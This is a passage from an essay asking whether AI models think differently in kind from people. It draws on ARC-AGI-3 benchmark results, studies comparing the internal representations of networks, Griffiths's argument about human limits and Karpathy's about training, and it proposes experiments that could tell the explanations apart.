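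A puzzle that is new to a person may be quite familiar to a model. In an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers and wasn't told which colours they stood for. In its reasoning, it nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that a computer confirms.

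The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test in which Guanghan Ning gave Opus 5 a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. The model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

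It is unclear how far this applies to Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute its record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation doesn't fit the 62.7% score well, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but says it hasn't shown that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

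Even if a lack of training explains most of the failures, needing that training could be a sign that models differ in kind from people. ARC Prize says that people's reasoning, unlike that of models, is not bound by what they know about a subject. If models need thousands of practice puzzles where people need none, they learn differently, and a different way of learning is one of the things that would make a mind different in kind.

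Human reasoning, like a language model's, depends on familiar material, though perhaps to a lesser degree. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who is old enough to drink beer, even though the logic is the same.

The form in which a system receives a problem can also cause strange errors. Karpathy mentions that language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text as tokens, so the word may arrive as two or three pieces, each represented by a number that doesn't show its letters. The information is missing from the input, as it is with metamers. A model can still learn how words are spelled, but only indirectly.

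Researchers disagree about how much receiving the game as numbers hurts models on ARC-AGI-3. A person sees at a glance that a blue block has moved, while a model has to find the change by comparing two lists of 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize argues that this isn't what holds models back. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness containing a strategy that researchers had written, though it received the same numbers both times. In another game, it scored 0% either way. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain from a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens. Nobody has independently verified its scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite view.

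The successes with better harnesses show that models can sometimes cope with the numbers, but the numbers may still be a handicap, since Zeng and colleagues' harness begins by having the model turn the grid into objects it can track. A fairer comparison would give people the same lists of numbers and see whether they made the same mistakes as the models.

Unusual failures are not confined to language models, since superhuman Go programs have lost to play that would not fool a human.

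### Comparing how systems represent things

Some researchers compare what happens inside systems as well as the answers they give. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The fifth number in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another, so researchers can't compare positions directly and instead compare the distances between positions within each network.

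| Picture | Position in network 1 | Position in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (5, 6) |
| Car | (6, 0) | (5, 11) |

None of the positions match, but in both networks the cat is 1 unit from the dog and 6 from the car, and the dog is 5 from the car. The networks have the same map, except that one version is rotated and shifted.

Real networks never agree this well, so researchers need a way to score partial agreement. One method is to give both networks the same 1,000 items and list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If the two lists share four neighbours on average, the score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

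Huh and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that more capable vision networks represent pictures more alike, and that better language models organise descriptions of pictures in ways that more closely match how vision networks organise the pictures. They proposed that networks are converging because all their data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Words and photographs are like those shadows, and a system that learns enough from either should form a similar representation of the world that produced them.

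Agreement between language and vision was above chance and rising, but the highest score was only about 0.16. With lists of ten, that means fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is mostly noise or a real difference. Some of it must be real, because a photograph contains details that no caption mentions, and a sentence can express things that no photograph shows.

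Jha and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the idea in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a program to translate the numbers that one text model assigns to a sentence into the numbers that another model would assign to it. The program was never given the same sentence in both forms, so it had to match the two sets of numbers by their overall structure alone. Its translations were often very close to the real values, which would be impossible if the models had organised language in unrelated ways. But all of these models were trained on human writing, which might explain the similarity.

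In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models three objects, such as a hammer, a banana and a pear, and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they calculated the 66 numbers per object that best predicted the models' choices. Many of the 66 corresponded to ideas that people use, such as whether something is an animal or food. The numbers also resembled those researchers had calculated from people's choices, and matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain.

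These results count against the view that AI is completely alien. A language model can organise everyday objects much as people do without having a body. But the task tests only similarity judgements about familiar objects, which people write about constantly. A model might reproduce the human answers by learning which words appear together, even if it thinks differently in other ways. The results are also compatible with the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, since two systems can agree that cats are like dogs and still recognise a cat by different clues.

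### How limits and training shape a mind

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human minds work as they do because people have limited time, computation and communication. He starts from the problems a mind has to solve and asks what a good solution would look like under those limits.

People have to learn from little data. A lifetime contains less than a million hours of experience, and some things, such as tigers, are too dangerous to learn to recognise from thousands of examples. People therefore need strong expectations, either built in or learned early, that point them towards the right conclusions. Engineers can instead give a machine more data. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, would take someone over 5,000 years to read aloud.

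People break problems into parts because their computation is limited. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions come from a huge table with little pattern. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, completing one stage at a time with methods that fit in a short booklet. Griffiths thinks Go programs can seem alien for a similar reason. A human player makes a move to capture a group or defend a corner, while a program may choose a move with no smaller goal that an onlooker could recognise, because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later.

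The last limit is that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. They teach, talk and write instead, and build institutions that preserve what earlier generations learned. A machine can copy everything it has learned directly to another machine, so it may not need language or teaching.

If Griffiths is right, machines should think differently from us when they lack our limits, and come to think more like us when they share them. ARC-AGI-3 partly illustrates this. Its scoring penalises every extra move, so a system has to learn from little experience with each game, as a person does. Astra did this by forming a compact set of rules and planning with them, but it had no comparable limit on computation. Running it on the 55 games in the private set with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted,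 and estimates that the electricity to match their brains' energy use would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Language models complicate Griffiths's argument, which was published when they had only begun to show how much a system could do by imitation. Language and subgoals may be ways for humans to cope with their limits, but a model trained on human writing can learn both without having those limits. Language models also have limits of their own. They do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and can process only a limited amount of text at once, so writing out intermediate steps and summarising earlier work can help them. A model that breaks a problem into parts may be copying people, or it may do so because this helps it work within its own limits, as it does for people.

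Karpathy emphasises what training rewards rather than what the system lacks. Evolution shaped animals to stay alive, reproduce and deal with allies and rivals. He says this favours general ability, because an animal faces many tasks at once and failing at one can be fatal. Developers train language models to imitate text, solve chosen problems and please users, a process Karpathy calls commercial evolution. A model can survive errors such as miscounting the letters in a word, so nothing forces its abilities to be even. In an interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy says developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals.

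He exaggerates how harsh evolution is, since animals often fail at things and survive. But his account explains some differences better than Griffiths's does. Giving an animal unlimited time and computation would not make it want a stranger's approval, and a model could have every human limit without fearing death. These are differences in aims, though, and two minds with different aims may still reason the same way.

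Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, see much less of a division between brains and language models. They describe both as networks that learn from experience to predict what comes next, including the results of their own actions. They think future systems will keep learning while people use them, and future chips will work more like brains, with millions of small processors storing their own information. If they are right, some of the differences Karpathy lists, such as a model's fixed store of knowledge, come from current engineering and may not last.

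Calling both humans and artificial systems predictors is too general to settle whether they differ in kind. That depends on whether they represent the world and learn about it in similar ways. A frog catching a fly, an economist and a weather model all make predictions, but this doesn't show that they are alike in those respects.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The resemblance between language models and people has at least three possible causes. Studying a system that had never learned from anything people made would help to distinguish them.

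| Possible cause of the resemblance | What should happen without human data |
|---|---|
| Models learned from human writing and photographs | Most of the resemblance disappears |
| Models and people learned about the same world | The resemblance remains, whatever the system's limits |
| Models and people face similar limits | The resemblance remains only in systems with those limits |

AlphaZero is the closest existing example of a system that learned without human influence. It learned chess without human games, yet researchers found many familiar human concepts in its network, along with some that grandmasters had missed. So human data can't be the only reason artificial systems develop human concepts. But people invented chess, and its rules alone make some ideas, such as king safety, useful to any strong player. A network trained on unlabelled photographs is a weaker example, because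 people chose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the picture.

A better test would use robots that explored a forest for several years with no human text, images or instructions. Some would have to learn from a few thousand hours of experience on a small processor, and could communicate only by sound. Others would have far more computing power and could copy one another's memories. Researchers could then show both groups of robots and some people the same 1,000 plants, animals and stones, and compare which ones each group treated as similar. If only the restricted robots grouped them as people do, that would support Griffiths. If both groups of robots did, the structure of the forest would be the more likely explanation. Engineers would still have chosen the robots' design and goals, so it would be worth repeating the test with several designs.

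To investigate a model's strange errors, researchers could take a type of puzzle that the model fails and train it on examples until it succeeds. They could then test the model, and people who have had the same practice, on new combinations of the same rules. If the model does about as well as the people, its original failure probably came from a gap in its training. If it fails after each change while the people adapt, even when both receive the puzzles in the same form, the model is learning something different from what people learn.
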